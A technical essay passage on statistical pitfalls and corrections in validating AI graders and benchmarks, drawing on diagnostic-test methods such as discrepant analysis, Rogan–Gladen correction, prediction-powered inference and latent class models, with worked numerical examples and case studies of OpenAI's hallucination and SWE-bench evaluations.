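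A second monitor can narrow the search for faults. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the Begg–Greenes method to three screening tests. It estimates the share of diseased patients from the verified cases and applies that share to the unverified ones. A developer could use this approach with two monitors by having people check everything that either one flags and a random sample of what both pass. The random sample costs the most to check and will seldom contain a fault, but only it can reveal the faults that both monitors miss.

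### Re-examining only the disagreements

In discrepant analysis, two labellers judge every case, and a more accurate method settles the cases on which they disagree. Where they agree, the analyst assumes that both are right and doesn't check a random sample of those cases.

Suppose a grader and a human rater each judge 2,000 claims, of which 200 are false. The grader flags 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones, while the rater flags 60% and 5%. Their errors are independent.

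| | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 96 | 9 |
| Only the grader flags | 64 | 171 |
| Only the rater flags | 24 | 81 |
| Neither flags | 16 | 1,539 |

An expert settles all 340 disagreements correctly. The revised labels then count 193 claims as false, of which the grader flagged 169, so its apparent sensitivity is 88% instead of 80%. The 16 false claims that both labellers missed drop out of the calculation, and the nine true claims that both flagged count as successes. The rater's apparent sensitivity is also too high, at 67% instead of 60%.

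Shared errors make this worse. If the rater catches only false claims that the grader also catches, no disagreement will reveal a false claim that the grader missed. The grader's apparent sensitivity is then 100%, even though it misses one false claim in five.

Settling disagreements can only raise the apparent agreement between the labellers, because a case can move from disagreement to agreement but never the other way. The FDA points out that even settling them by coin flip would raise apparent agreement. In the example, the grader catches 50% of the claims that the rater flagged. Deciding each of the 340 disagreements by coin flip would raise this apparent sensitivity to about 81%.

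### The chlamydia dispute

Microbiologists argued about discrepant analysis in the 1990s, when laboratories began to test for chlamydia by amplifying the bacterium's genetic material. The older reference method, growing the bacterium in a cell culture, missed many infections, so a positive result on the new test might well be right even when the culture was negative. Laboratories ran further tests on specimens with this pair of results and reclassified the patients whose infections they confirmed.

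The statistician Alula Hadgu criticised the practice in *The Lancet* in 1996, and the epidemiologist William Miller published a detailed critique in 1998. They objected that the new test's results determined which patients were retested and could be reclassified as infected, which biased the evaluation in the test's favour.

Green, Black and Johnson partly defended discrepant analysis in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998). They compared it with the realistic alternative of treating the culture as correct. Discrepant analysis estimated specificity with only a small bias, generally smaller than that of the culture alone. The accuracy of its sensitivity estimates depended critically on whether the culture's specificity was exactly 100% or slightly lower.

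The table below shows why, using the example of 2,000 claims. As in the chlamydia procedure, the expert re-examines only claims that the grader flagged and the rater passed. The grader's true sensitivity is 80% and its true specificity is 90% throughout.

| Rater's false-alarm rate | Grader scored against the rater (sensitivity, specificity) | After re-examination (sensitivity, specificity) |
|---|---|---|
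| 0% | 80%, 87% | 87%, 90% |
| 1% | 71%, 87% | 80%, 90% |
| 5% | 50%, 87% | 62%, 90% |

Re-examination improves the specificity estimate in every row, as the defenders found. When the rater raises no false alarms, the original sensitivity estimate is correct and re-examination makes it wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, two biases happen to cancel and the revised sensitivity estimate is correct. At 5%, the revised estimate is still far too low, though better than the original. An analyst who doesn't know the rater's false-alarm rate can't tell which row applies.

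Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the bias usually favoured the new test. The FDA eventually sided with the critics. Its 2007 guidance gives an example with 220 people, in which settling the disagreements raises the apparent agreement between two tests from 95.9% to 99.5%. The revised table overstates the new test's sensitivity as 98% instead of 86%, because both tests missed six of the 51 people who had the condition.

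The FDA states that it knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by checking only the disagreements, even with a proper reference standard. It recommends also checking a random sample of the agreements. In the example of 2,000 claims, people could check all 105 claims that both labellers flagged and a random fifth of the 1,555 that both passed. They would probably find between one and six of the 16 false claims that both labellers missed, which would put the grader's estimated sensitivity between 75% and 85%.

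Discrepant analysis nevertheless remained in use. *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay* evaluated a test for two causes of pneumonia. For one of them, sensitivity rose from 91% to 100% and specificity from 96% to 100% after laboratory staff re-tested the only three disagreements among 58 specimens. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* took the better approach of reporting its investigation of the disagreements separately and leaving the original accuracy figures unchanged.

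Some chlamydia researchers switched to classifying a patient as infected when at least two of four comparison tests were positive. This rule doesn't use the new test's result, but *Evaluation of screening tests for detecting Chlamydia trachomatis* (2012) found that it can also be highly biased.

Settled disagreements do show which labeller is more accurate. In the example, the rater was right on 195 of the 340 disagreements and the grader on 145. The cases where they agreed add equally to both scores, so the rater's overall accuracy on these claims was exactly 2.5 percentage points higher (50/2,000). But the disagreements can't show whether the two accuracies are 91.5% and 89%, as they are here, or much lower.

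### The GPT-5 hallucination grader

OpenAI used disagreements to defend the grader behind several of its GPT-5 hallucination figures. The grader checked responses to typical ChatGPT prompts for factual errors. OpenAI used its labels to calculate the reductions given earlier for gpt-5-thinking. The reductions were smaller for gpt-5-main, a faster model that OpenAI compared with GPT-4o, at 26% in the share of erroneous claims and 44% in responses with a major error.

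People agreed with OpenAI's grader on 75% of claims, and OpenAI concluded from the disagreements that the grader caught more real errors than they did. That may well be right, but it doesn't show that the grader was accurate. In the 2,000-claim example, inspecting the disagreements would lead to the same conclusion, because the grader caught 64 false claims that the rater missed, while the rater caught only 24 that the grader missed. Yet 171 of the 235 claims that only the grader flagged were true, and the rater was more accurate overall. OpenAI did not publish how many of its disagreements were real errors and how many were false alarms, so readers can't tell whether its grader had a similar problem.

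The inspection also left out the claims on which the grader and the people agreed, so it could not find errors that both had missed. Suppose the grader caught errors in 6% of all claims, and both it and the people missed errors in another 4%. The grader's sensitivity would then be at most 60%. Both are most likely to miss plausible falsehoods that are hard to look up.

People judged only claims that the grader had extracted, which is another form of partial verification. If the grader did not extract a false claim, nobody checked it, and it counted as neither an agreement nor a disagreement. A grader that extracted half of a response's claims and labeled them all correctly would get a perfect score on this check while missing about half of the errors.

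If the grader's error rates were the same for the old and new models, the reported percentage reductions are still correct or too small. But OpenAI published only one agreement figure for the whole validation, so we can't confirm that the rates were the same. In a stronger check, people would read complete responses from each model and list the claims themselves. They would then judge a random sample of the claims that the grader passed, including those on which earlier raters had agreed with it.

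### Auditing only the items that models fail

Benchmark audits often focus on the questions that models get wrong, because auditors assume that a question a model gets right is probably sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one such audit. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems, and a model solves one if its code change passes a set of tests. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported.

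The audit found material flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). Those 82 are 16% of the whole benchmark, so the true share of flawed problems is at least that high. The audit can't give an upper limit because it didn't review the other 362 problems in the same way.

The selection also determined which kinds of flaw the engineers were likely to find. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the problem description didn't. One set of tests imported a function by a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. Both flaws make correct work fail. Tests that are too weak let incomplete work pass, so problems with that flaw would mostly be among the ones that o3 solved.

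OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, and found tests that were too weak. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the issue engineers chose most often, while a review by AI agents with human supervision gave a figure of 4.1%. An automated filter had processed the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 tasks, so it could flag suspicious passes as well as failures. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

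In this audit, only the 286 tasks that the filter flagged received detailed reviews, and 200 or 249 of them were judged broken, depending on the method. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is broken therefore includes no broken tasks from the 445 that the filter passed. If 10% of those were also broken, the estimate would rise by about six percentage points. Reviewing a random sample of 100 of them in detail would show whether the filter had missed many broken tasks.

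OpenAI was right to audit the problems that models failed in SWE-bench Verified, because progress had slowed and it wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. The results of such an audit are less suitable for correcting scores. When Jin, Zhu and colleagues corrected 100 randomly chosen text-to-SQL examples, about 16 of each agent's answers changed from fail to pass and about 8 changed from pass to fail. An audit of failures alone would have missed the answers wrongly marked as passes.

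The bias is larger if people re-check only the new model's failures. If two models both have a true error rate of 10%, the earlier answer key, in which 5% of entries are wrong and never match a model's answer, gives each a measured error rate of 14.5%. If the developer then reviews the new model's failures and restores credit for its correct answers, that model's measured error rate falls to 10%. The developer would report 31% fewer errors for a model that is no better. Reviewing both models' failures would remove this advantage.

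A pass is weak evidence that a problem is sound. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that the company had judged almost impossible. One problem's tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning drew on information from the software's release notes. OpenAI took this as evidence that the model had seen relevant material in training.

### Testing on an earlier model's failures

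The choice of prompts can create a false improvement even when every label is correct. Suppose models A and B each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts. Each model fails on the same prompts every time, but A's failures are unrelated to B's. If a developer builds a test from the 100 prompts that A failed, B will fail on only about 10 of them. B appears to have 90% fewer failures, although the two models are equally good. A test built from B's failures would show the same advantage for A.

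Some of a model's failures are random, which has a similar effect. If A instead failed at random on one attempt in ten, running it again on the prompts it had failed would remove 90% of the failures without any change to the model. The developer can correct for this by rerunning A and using the new results as the baseline. Rerunning A doesn't help when it fails on the same prompts every time. A fairer test would then include every prompt that either model failed, which is about 190 prompts, with each model failing 100 of them.

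OpenAI built one of its hallucination tests for GPT-6 Astra from conversations users of its earlier models had flagged for factual errors. It measured how often a model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged error. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the first measure and significantly better on the second. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination, so error rates on them should be much higher than in ordinary use.

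This warning is about the absolute rates, but the selection can also distort the comparison between Sol and Astra. OpenAI says only that the users had "prior models". If some were using Sol, the test includes conversations chosen because Sol had failed on them, but none chosen because Astra had. If they were all using older models, the bias is probably smaller, but Sol may still share more of those models' weaknesses. Suppose Sol and Astra each fail on 10% of all prompts, but on prompts where an older model failed, Sol fails on 40% and Astra on 20%. The test would then show Astra making half as many errors as Sol.

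OpenAI is more explicit about the comparison in its jailbreak tests, which measure whether a model refuses harmful requests disguised to get past its training. It built a fixed set of prompts by instructing attacking models to find prompts that worked on past GPT models. The system card describes the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and Sol as "expected" for that reason. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data. This helps show that Astra hadn't just learned one attacker's methods, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage.

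A different jailbreak test reduces the problem by letting the attackers read each model's replies over several turns and change their approach. They can therefore look for Astra's weaknesses as well as those of older models. Astra also improved on this test, which is better evidence of improved robustness than a high score on prompts designed to defeat its predecessors.

Tests based on old failures are still useful for checking whether a developer has fixed known problems. If a user reported that a model invented a court case, such a test can show whether the new model invents it too. OpenAI's second measure does this. These tests also collect many examples of faults that would be scarce in a random sample, which helps developers study their causes. But they are much worse at finding new faults. In the example of A and B, the test contains only about 10 of the 100 prompts on which B fails.

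### Cases that are too easy or too hard

The choice of cases also affects a grader's measured accuracy. Medical researchers use "spectrum bias" to mean errors caused by leaving part of the range of patients out of a study. The FDA gives the example of studies that include only people who are very healthy or have severe disease. A test can separate these groups easily, so it looks more accurate than it will be in a clinic, where many patients fall in between.

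A developer can make the same mistake by validating a grader on obvious hallucinations and plainly correct answers. Suppose the grader catches 95% of obvious faults but only 50% of subtle ones. If half of the old model's faults are obvious, the grader's sensitivity on that model is 72.5%. If training has removed most of the obvious faults, so that only one in ten of the new model's faults is obvious, its sensitivity on the new model is 54.5%. The 95% sensitivity measured in validation is therefore too high for both models, and the improvement is exaggerated because the grader misses a larger share of the new model's faults.

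A validation set built from past failures can make the grader look worse than it is in ordinary use if it contains mostly difficult cases. A developer who used the sensitivity measured on that set to correct a fault rate measured in production would then overestimate the number of missed faults. For this correction, the validation sample needs the same mix of obvious and subtle faults as each model produces in use, so the faults need to come from that model's own responses.

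## Correcting a fault rate with a sample of human labels

A developer can combine human labels on a random sample of a model's responses with the grader's verdicts on all the responses. Depending on the method, the resulting estimate of the fault rate can be either more or less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

Suppose 5% of a model's 10,000 responses are faulty. The grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so it flags 8.75% of the 10,000 responses. People label a random sample of 500 responses, and the developer treats their labels as correct. A typical sample looks like this.

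| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| Passed | 5 | 451 | 456 |
| Total | 25 | 475 | 500 |

The simplest estimate uses only the human labels, not the grader's. People found faults in 25 of 500 responses, or 5%, with a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/500), about 1.0 percentage point. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.4% to 7.3%.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

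Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard medical correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves p = f + (s − f)θ for the fault rate:

θ = (p − f)/(s − f)

In the sample, the grader flagged 24 of 475 sound responses (f = 5.05%) and 20 of 25 faulty ones (s = 80%). Subtracting f from the overall flag rate of 8.75% leaves 3.70%, and dividing that by J (0.749) gives a corrected fault rate of 4.9%.

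The variance has three parts, one for each quantity the developer has to estimate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²

Here N is the number of graded responses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound and faulty responses that people labelled. The standard error in the example is 1.4 points, which is larger than the 1.0 points from the human labels alone. About 79% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, f. With 475 sound responses, f has a standard error of one point, and each point of error in f moves the corrected fault rate by about 1.3 points. If the developer knew s and f exactly, the standard error would be 0.4 points.

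Lee and colleagues pair this correction with a confidence interval that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014. It first adds one flagged and one passed response to each of the two groups that people labelled. In the example, s becomes 21/27 and f becomes 25/477. It also adds z²/2 flagged and z²/2 passed responses to the full set, where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The adjusted estimate θ̃ is 4.86%. The interval's centre then moves by:

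d = 2z² [θ̃ s̃(1 − s̃)/(m₁ + 2) − (1 − θ̃) f̃(1 − f̃)/(m₀ + 2)]

The tildes mark adjusted values. In the example, d is 0.16 points and the interval is 5.0% ± 2.9 points, or 2.1% to 7.9%. In Lee and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 graded responses and 200 human labels, these intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, whatever the model's accuracy.

They also recommend choosing how many faulty and sound responses to label. A developer labels a pilot set of about ten of each, estimates the grader's two error rates, and then labels more of whichever type narrows the confidence interval most. This helped in their simulations, but in the example even the best split leaves the standard error at 1.4 points.

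### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't estimate s and f. It measures how far the grader's flag rate is from the human fault rate within the labelled sample, and adds that gap to the grader's overall rate:

θ = p + (human fault rate in the sample − flag rate in the sample)

In the example, this is 8.75% + (5.0% − 8.8%), or about 5.0%. The standard error is 1.1 points, which is still slightly worse than ignoring the grader.

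Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ that controls how much the grader's verdicts count:

θ = human fault rate in the sample + λ × (p − flag rate in the sample)

Comparing the grader's flag rate in the sample with its rate across all the responses helps show whether the sample contains too many or too few faults. If the grader flags 10% of the sample but only 8.75% of all the responses, the sample probably contains too many, and the estimate should come down. The adjustment should be larger when flags better distinguish faulty responses from sound ones. For yes-or-no labels, the best λ is the share of flagged responses that are faulty minus the share of passed responses that are faulty. In the sample this is 20/44 − 5/456, or 0.44, and using it lowers the standard error to 0.8 points.

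Of all responses, 8.75% were flagged. People checked 44 of these and found 20 faulty. The other 91.25% passed, and people found 5 faulty among the 456 they checked. Weighting each group's fault rate by its share of all responses gives an estimated overall rate of 0.0875 × 20/44 + 0.9125 × 5/456, or 5.0%. The Begg–Greenes correction for verification bias uses the same arithmetic.

All four estimates use the same formula with different values of λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the original PPI. Fiedler shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction corresponds to λ = 1/J, which is 1.33 here. The table gives each method's estimate for the typical sample and for two slightly unlucky ones. The first unlucky sample has five more false alarms than the typical one, and the second has five more faulty responses, four of them flagged.

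| Method | λ | Typical sample | Five extra false alarms | Five extra faults | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 1.0 points |
| PPI++ | about 0.45 | 5.0% | 4.6% | 5.6% | 0.8 points |
| PPI | 1 | 5.0% | 4.0% | 5.2% | 1.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.33 | 4.9% | 3.6% | 4.9% | 1.4 points |

Using the grader protects the estimate against a sample that happens to contain too many or too few faults, but it adds chance variation in the number of false alarms. When faults are rare, most flags are false alarms, so a large λ adds more noise than it removes. In this case, any λ between zero and about 0.89 gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives the general condition: the original PPI is less precise than the human labels whenever the variance of the grader's verdicts is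 more than twice their covariance with the truth. That condition holds here, since the variance is 0.080 and twice the covariance is 0.071.

Correction works better when faults are common. At a fault rate of 30% with the same grader, the standard error is 2.0 points for the human labels alone, 1.8 for Rogan–Gladen and 1.4 for both kinds of PPI. Lee and colleagues derive that, when a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone only if both exceed about 85% at a fault rate of 50%, or about 96% at 5%.

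PPI++ avoids the problem because λ shrinks towards zero as the grader gets worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe it as essentially never worse than human labels alone. But the developer has to estimate λ from the sample, so PPI++ can be slightly worse when there are very few labels.

### The disagreement over which to use

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ordering in the example holds for every imperfect grader that is better than chance. With large samples and yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any estimator can be without further assumptions. The original PPI comes next, and Rogan–Gladen is always less precise than PPI.

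They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. They used 41 to 49 human votes per pair of models to correct the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2, whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen. Since a win rate can only lie between 0 and 1, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were almost uninformative. Lee and colleagues got narrower Rogan–Gladen intervals, with 95% intervals 0.18 to 0.27 wide, also using Chatbot Arena votes but with other models and GPT-4.1-mini as the grader.

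Lee and colleagues accept that PPI can be more precise, but they prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the labelled responses have a different fault rate from the responses being measured. Developers often label one set of responses in advance and reuse it, and such sets usually contain extra faults so that the grader's mistakes are easier to study.

Suppose the 500 labelled responses come from a set in which half are faulty, and the grader's s and f are the same as before. People find faults in 50% of the set and the grader flags 42.5%. PPI adds this 7.5-point gap to the flag rate of 8.75% and gives an estimate of 16%. PPI++ gives 24%. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 5%, although its standard error rises to 1.8 points. Lee and colleagues also found that only Rogan–Gladen, of the estimators they compared, stayed unbiased when they fixed a model's accuracy at 50% and varied the labelled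 set's accuracy from 25% to 75%.

This advantage depends on s and f being the same in both sets. They often differ, as they did for Li's coding agents and Fiedler's two small models.

Fiedler's study of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B is the most direct test of the choice, because it also corrected each model with its own labels. In mathematics, Gemma 3's true lead was 0.3 points. The PPI++ estimates put it behind by 0.4 to 0.9 points, with intervals that included the true gap. In biology, Gemma 3's true lead was 4.8 points.

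| Biology, labels from each model | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | −0.2 points (−64 to +53) | −6.6 points (−64 to +35) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 points (+6 to +24) | +13.7 points (+4 to +22) |
| PPI++ with twice the labels | +14.2 points (+9 to +20) | +13.3 points (+8 to +19) |

Rogan–Gladen's intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the lead in the right direction but overstated its size almost threefold, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value. One unrepresentative sample of labelled questions could explain this, because PPI++ depends mostly on the human labels when J is low. Fiedler concludes that model-specific PPI++ performs best of the methods tested, and that a developer with a very low J should weaken the claim instead of searching for a better formula.

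The disagreement is therefore mostly about which labels a developer has. The case for PPI++ is strong when the labels cover a random sample of the new model's own responses. Rogan–Gladen is useful when the labels come from somewhere else and the developer has evidence that s and f still hold for the new model.

### Labelling some responses more often than others

PPI++ as described gives every response the same chance of a human label, which wastes effort when faults are rare. In the example, 456 of the 500 labels went to responses that the grader passed, and 451 of those were sound. Augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW) lets a developer label responses that the grader flagged more often without biasing the result.

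It works in three steps. The developer first predicts the chance m that each response is faulty, using the grader's verdict and anything else that helps, such as length or task type. The developer then gives each response a known probability φ of a human label and draws the sample. The last step averages the following quantity over all N responses:

m + (R/φ) × (Y − m)

R is 1 if people labelled the response and 0 if not, and Y is 1 if they found a fault. Every response contributes its prediction, and a labelled one also contributes the prediction's error, multiplied by 1/φ to stand for similar unlabelled responses. The result is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, because the developer chose φ, the probability of labelling a response, and knows it exactly. The prediction for a response must not use that response's own label, so developers usually split the data into parts and predict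 each part from the others.

The best φ is proportional to √(m(1 − m)), which is largest when a response is equally likely to be faulty or not. In the example, a flagged response has a 46% chance of being faulty and a passed one has a 1% chance, so flagged responses should be almost five times as likely to get a label. With 500 labels, people would check about 157 flagged responses and 343 passed ones. The standard error falls from 0.8 to 0.6 points. Without the grader, people would have to label almost 1,200 responses to get the same standard error.

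The drawback is that each missed fault they find carries more weight. They would expect to find about four, each adding roughly a quarter of a point to the fault rate. φ therefore needs a minimum value, and the usual confidence interval is only approximate when the estimate depends on so few cases.

Ameur and colleagues tested random audits of this kind in the partly simulated benchmark described earlier, where a shared correction was off by 16.8 points on average. Labelling a random sample of each agent's own trajectories reduced the average error to 2.3 points, or 2.1 when φ was chosen by uncertainty. The 95% intervals contained the true value 93.9% and 95.0% of the time, respectively. In another simulation, with 48 kinds of trajectory, labelling a random 12% gave an average error of about 2 points. Estimating error rates separately for each kind gave an average error of 7.7 points, even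 with 4,800 labels.

Choosing φ by uncertainty helped much less in their simulations than in the example above. Equal probabilities gave a variance only 7.7% above the lowest possible, compared with 62% in the example. The difference is probably because faults are rare in the example and a flag changes the chance of a fault enormously. A developer must first estimate that chance from a pilot sample, and Ameur and colleagues found that a two-stage audit gained nothing over equal probabilities with 20,000 trajectories. Its variance came within 2% of the lowest possible only with 500,000.

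Even a well-designed audit can mislead if auditors check the interval after every few labels and stop when the result looks decisive. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every episode, up to 3,000 episodes, it contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. A confidence sequence, an interval designed for repeated checks, did so in 99.5% of runs but was wider. Treating related tasks as independent can also mislead. When Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 40 software repositories with ten tasks each, this mistake produced at least one false difference between systems in 18.8% of runs. Accounting for the grouping of tasks by repository reduced this to 3.5%.

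### How many labels a grader can save

In the example, PPI++ makes 500 human labels as useful as about 730. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that this saving depends only on the correlation ρ between the grader's verdicts and the truth. With unlimited graded responses, n human labels are as useful as n/(1 − ρ²) would be alone. Here ρ² is 0.33, so even a million graded responses would make 500 labels only as useful as about 750.

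Their main theorem shows that when a grader is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of removing the bias can save more than half the human labels. The reason is easiest to see when faults are rare, because ρ² is then roughly the grader's sensitivity multiplied by its precision. If the model is wrong on 5% of responses and the grader's verdicts are wrong on at least 5%, then in the best case the grader catches every fault and all its errors are false alarms. Those false alarms are at least as common as the real faults, so precision is at most 50% and ρ² is at most about a half.

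The example meets this condition, since the grader's verdicts are right on 94.25% of responses and the model is right on 95%. Despite its 94% agreement rate, the grader saves only a third of the labels. In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, Dorner and colleagues saw savings above a half only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones. The limit applies when developers evaluate a new model that may be better than any available grader, which is when they most want to save labels.

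Chen and colleagues' later result also supports the limit, since it rules out a better formula that uses the same labels and verdicts. But the limit assumes that people label responses drawn at random, without regard to the grader's verdict. The AIPW design in the example drops that assumption, and its saving of 58% exceeds the limit. A grader's score can also carry more information than a yes-or-no verdict, although Dorner and colleagues prove a somewhat weaker version of the limit for graders that give scores.

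### When the error rates are known only within ranges

When nobody can label the new model's responses and a developer has only rough estimates of s and f from earlier work, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a range for the fault rate. Suppose the flag rate is 8.75%, s is between 70% and 90%, and f is between 3% and 7%. The fault rate is then between (8.75 − 7)/0.83, or 2.1%, when s and f are both at their highest, and (8.75 − 3)/0.67, or 8.6%, when both are at their lowest. Sampling error widens this range.

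When two models are compared, the width of the range for the improvement depends on whether s and f are the same for both. Suppose the old model's flag rate was 12.5%, so the difference in flag rates is 3.75 points. If both models share the same s and f, the true improvement is 3.75/J. J can be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87, so the improvement is between 4.3 and 6.0 points. If each model can have its own s and f within the same ranges, the new model could be anywhere from 12 points better to 2 points worse. A developer who reports the first range is assuming that both models share the same s and f, and the ranges for s and f are not evidence for that.

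Ameur and colleagues use a similar bound when the labelled set lacks some kinds of response. In their example, 20% of an agent's trajectories were of a kind with no usable labels. The other 80% contributed 44.5 percentage points to its success rate, so the rate had to be between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Extrapolating from short trajectories gave 43.1%, which is below the lower bound.

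Ranges can also make an estimate more stable when there are only a few labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates θ, s and f together by maximum likelihood, but restricts s and f to 75% credible intervals calculated from the human labels. In the example, s would have to be between about 69% and 87%, and f between about 4.1% and 6.4%. Narrow ranges reduce the variance but introduce bias if they exclude the true rates, which a 75% interval will do fairly often. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of other methods that treat all responses alike. A version that grouped responses by the grader's confidence had an error up to about 30% lower than that of the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

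A developer may only need to show that the fault rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert a limit α on the fault rate into a limit on the flag rate, f + Jα, and then lower it to allow for uncertainty in s and f:

threshold = f + Jα − 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/N + α² s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − α)² f(1 − f)/m₀]

where α′ is f + Jα, and 1.645 sets the chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model at about 5%. With the example's true rates and 25 faulty labels, a limit of 10% becomes a threshold of about 10.4% on the flag rate. The model's 8.75% is below it, so it passes. A limit of 7% gives a threshold of 8.4%, and the model fails. If the developer knew s and f exactly, the second threshold would be about 9.7% and the model would pass.

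A direct test using only the human labels would also narrowly pass the model at 7%, since 25 faults in 500 is 5%, just below the test's 5.1% cutoff. Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition under which their test is more powerful than a direct one, and the example doesn't meet it. Tests based on PPI also usually did better than theirs in their experiments. They favour their own approach because it shows how good the grader is, which helps developers choose a grader.

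### Which labels to buy

Comparing two models requires human labels on responses from each. If the old model's responses are already labeled, most of the labeling budget can go to the new model. If neither model has labels, an almost equal split is close to the best one. A developer who changes graders can reuse existing labels by running the new grader on the stored responses.

If the two models' answers are short enough to compare directly, people need to label only the prompts on which the answers differ. Two identical answers are either both right or both wrong, so they don't affect the difference between the models' fault rates. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) proves that the number of labels needed is proportional to the share of prompts on which the models differ, so if they differ on a tenth of prompts, the developer needs about a tenth as many labels. A grader can help choose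 which differing answers people check, as long as each has some minimum chance of being chosen and the choice doesn't depend on the human label. Unlike discrepant analysis, this method is safe because the disagreement is between two models rather than two labellers.

Free-form responses almost always differ, so the developer has to sample. A reasonable default is to label 100 or so random responses from each model first, use them to estimate how often flagged and passed responses are faulty, and then label a larger share of the flagged responses and estimate the fault rate with AIPW. An equal-probability sample with PPI++ is simpler and still uses the grader. Rogan–Gladen with borrowed labels is a fallback when the new model's responses can't be labelled. Reporting a range is safer if there is no evidence that s and f are the same for the new model as for the responses the labels came from.

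The number of human labels needed depends mainly on how rare the faults are. The table shows how many labels are needed per model for an 80% chance of detecting that the fault rate has halved, at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes 10,000 graded responses per model and that the grader from the example is equally accurate for both models.

| Fall in the fault rate | Human labels alone | PPI++ | AIPW, flagged responses labelled more often |
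|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 430 | 260 | 180 |
| 5% to 2.5% | 900 | 650 | 370 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 2,000 | 970 |

If every response is equally likely to be labelled, the grader saves almost no labelling at low fault rates. Labelling flagged responses more often keeps the saving near 60%. The figures in the last column are minimums, because in each row people would expect to find only one or two of the new model's faults that the grader missed. A developer who can collect more labels should use them on responses that the grader passed.

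## Estimating error rates when no label can be trusted

The corrections in the last section all treat a sample of human labels as true, but sometimes nobody can supply labels that reliable. People may be unable to tell whether a long proof is sound or whether a model's stated reasoning is honest, so a developer may have only several graders' verdicts on the same responses. A latent class model uses only these verdicts and treats the truth as unobserved. It finds the fault rate, and each grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, that best reproduce how often the graders agree and disagree.

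### Counting the unknowns

Suppose two graders label the same responses. Both flag 12% of them, only grader 1 flags another 12%, only grader 2 flags 10%, and neither flags 66%. The four shares add up to 100%, so only three of them are independent, but there are five unknowns: the fault rate and two error rates for each grader. Even if the graders' errors are conditionally independent, very different values of these unknowns fit the shares exactly.

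| Fault rate | Grader 1 (s, f) | Grader 2 (s, f) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 89%, 13% | 81%, 12% |
| 20% | 80%, 10% | 70%, 10% |
| 40% | 57%, 2% | 53%, 2% |

Statisticians call such a fault rate "not identified". Labelling more responses would measure the four shares more precisely, but all three answers would still fit. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens*, a study of infected foot wounds, had this problem with two tests. The estimates changed with the starting values given to the software, so the researchers relied instead on a model that included a third test.

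There are two classic ways to get enough information.

| Design | Independent frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two labellers, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two labellers, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three labellers, one population | 7 | 7 |

Hui and Walter proposed the two-population design in 1980. A second population adds three frequencies but only one unknown, its own fault rate, as long as the labellers make errors at the same rates in both populations. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists equal error rates as one of the method's assumptions, along with conditional independence. The two fault rates must also differ, because otherwise the second population adds no new information.

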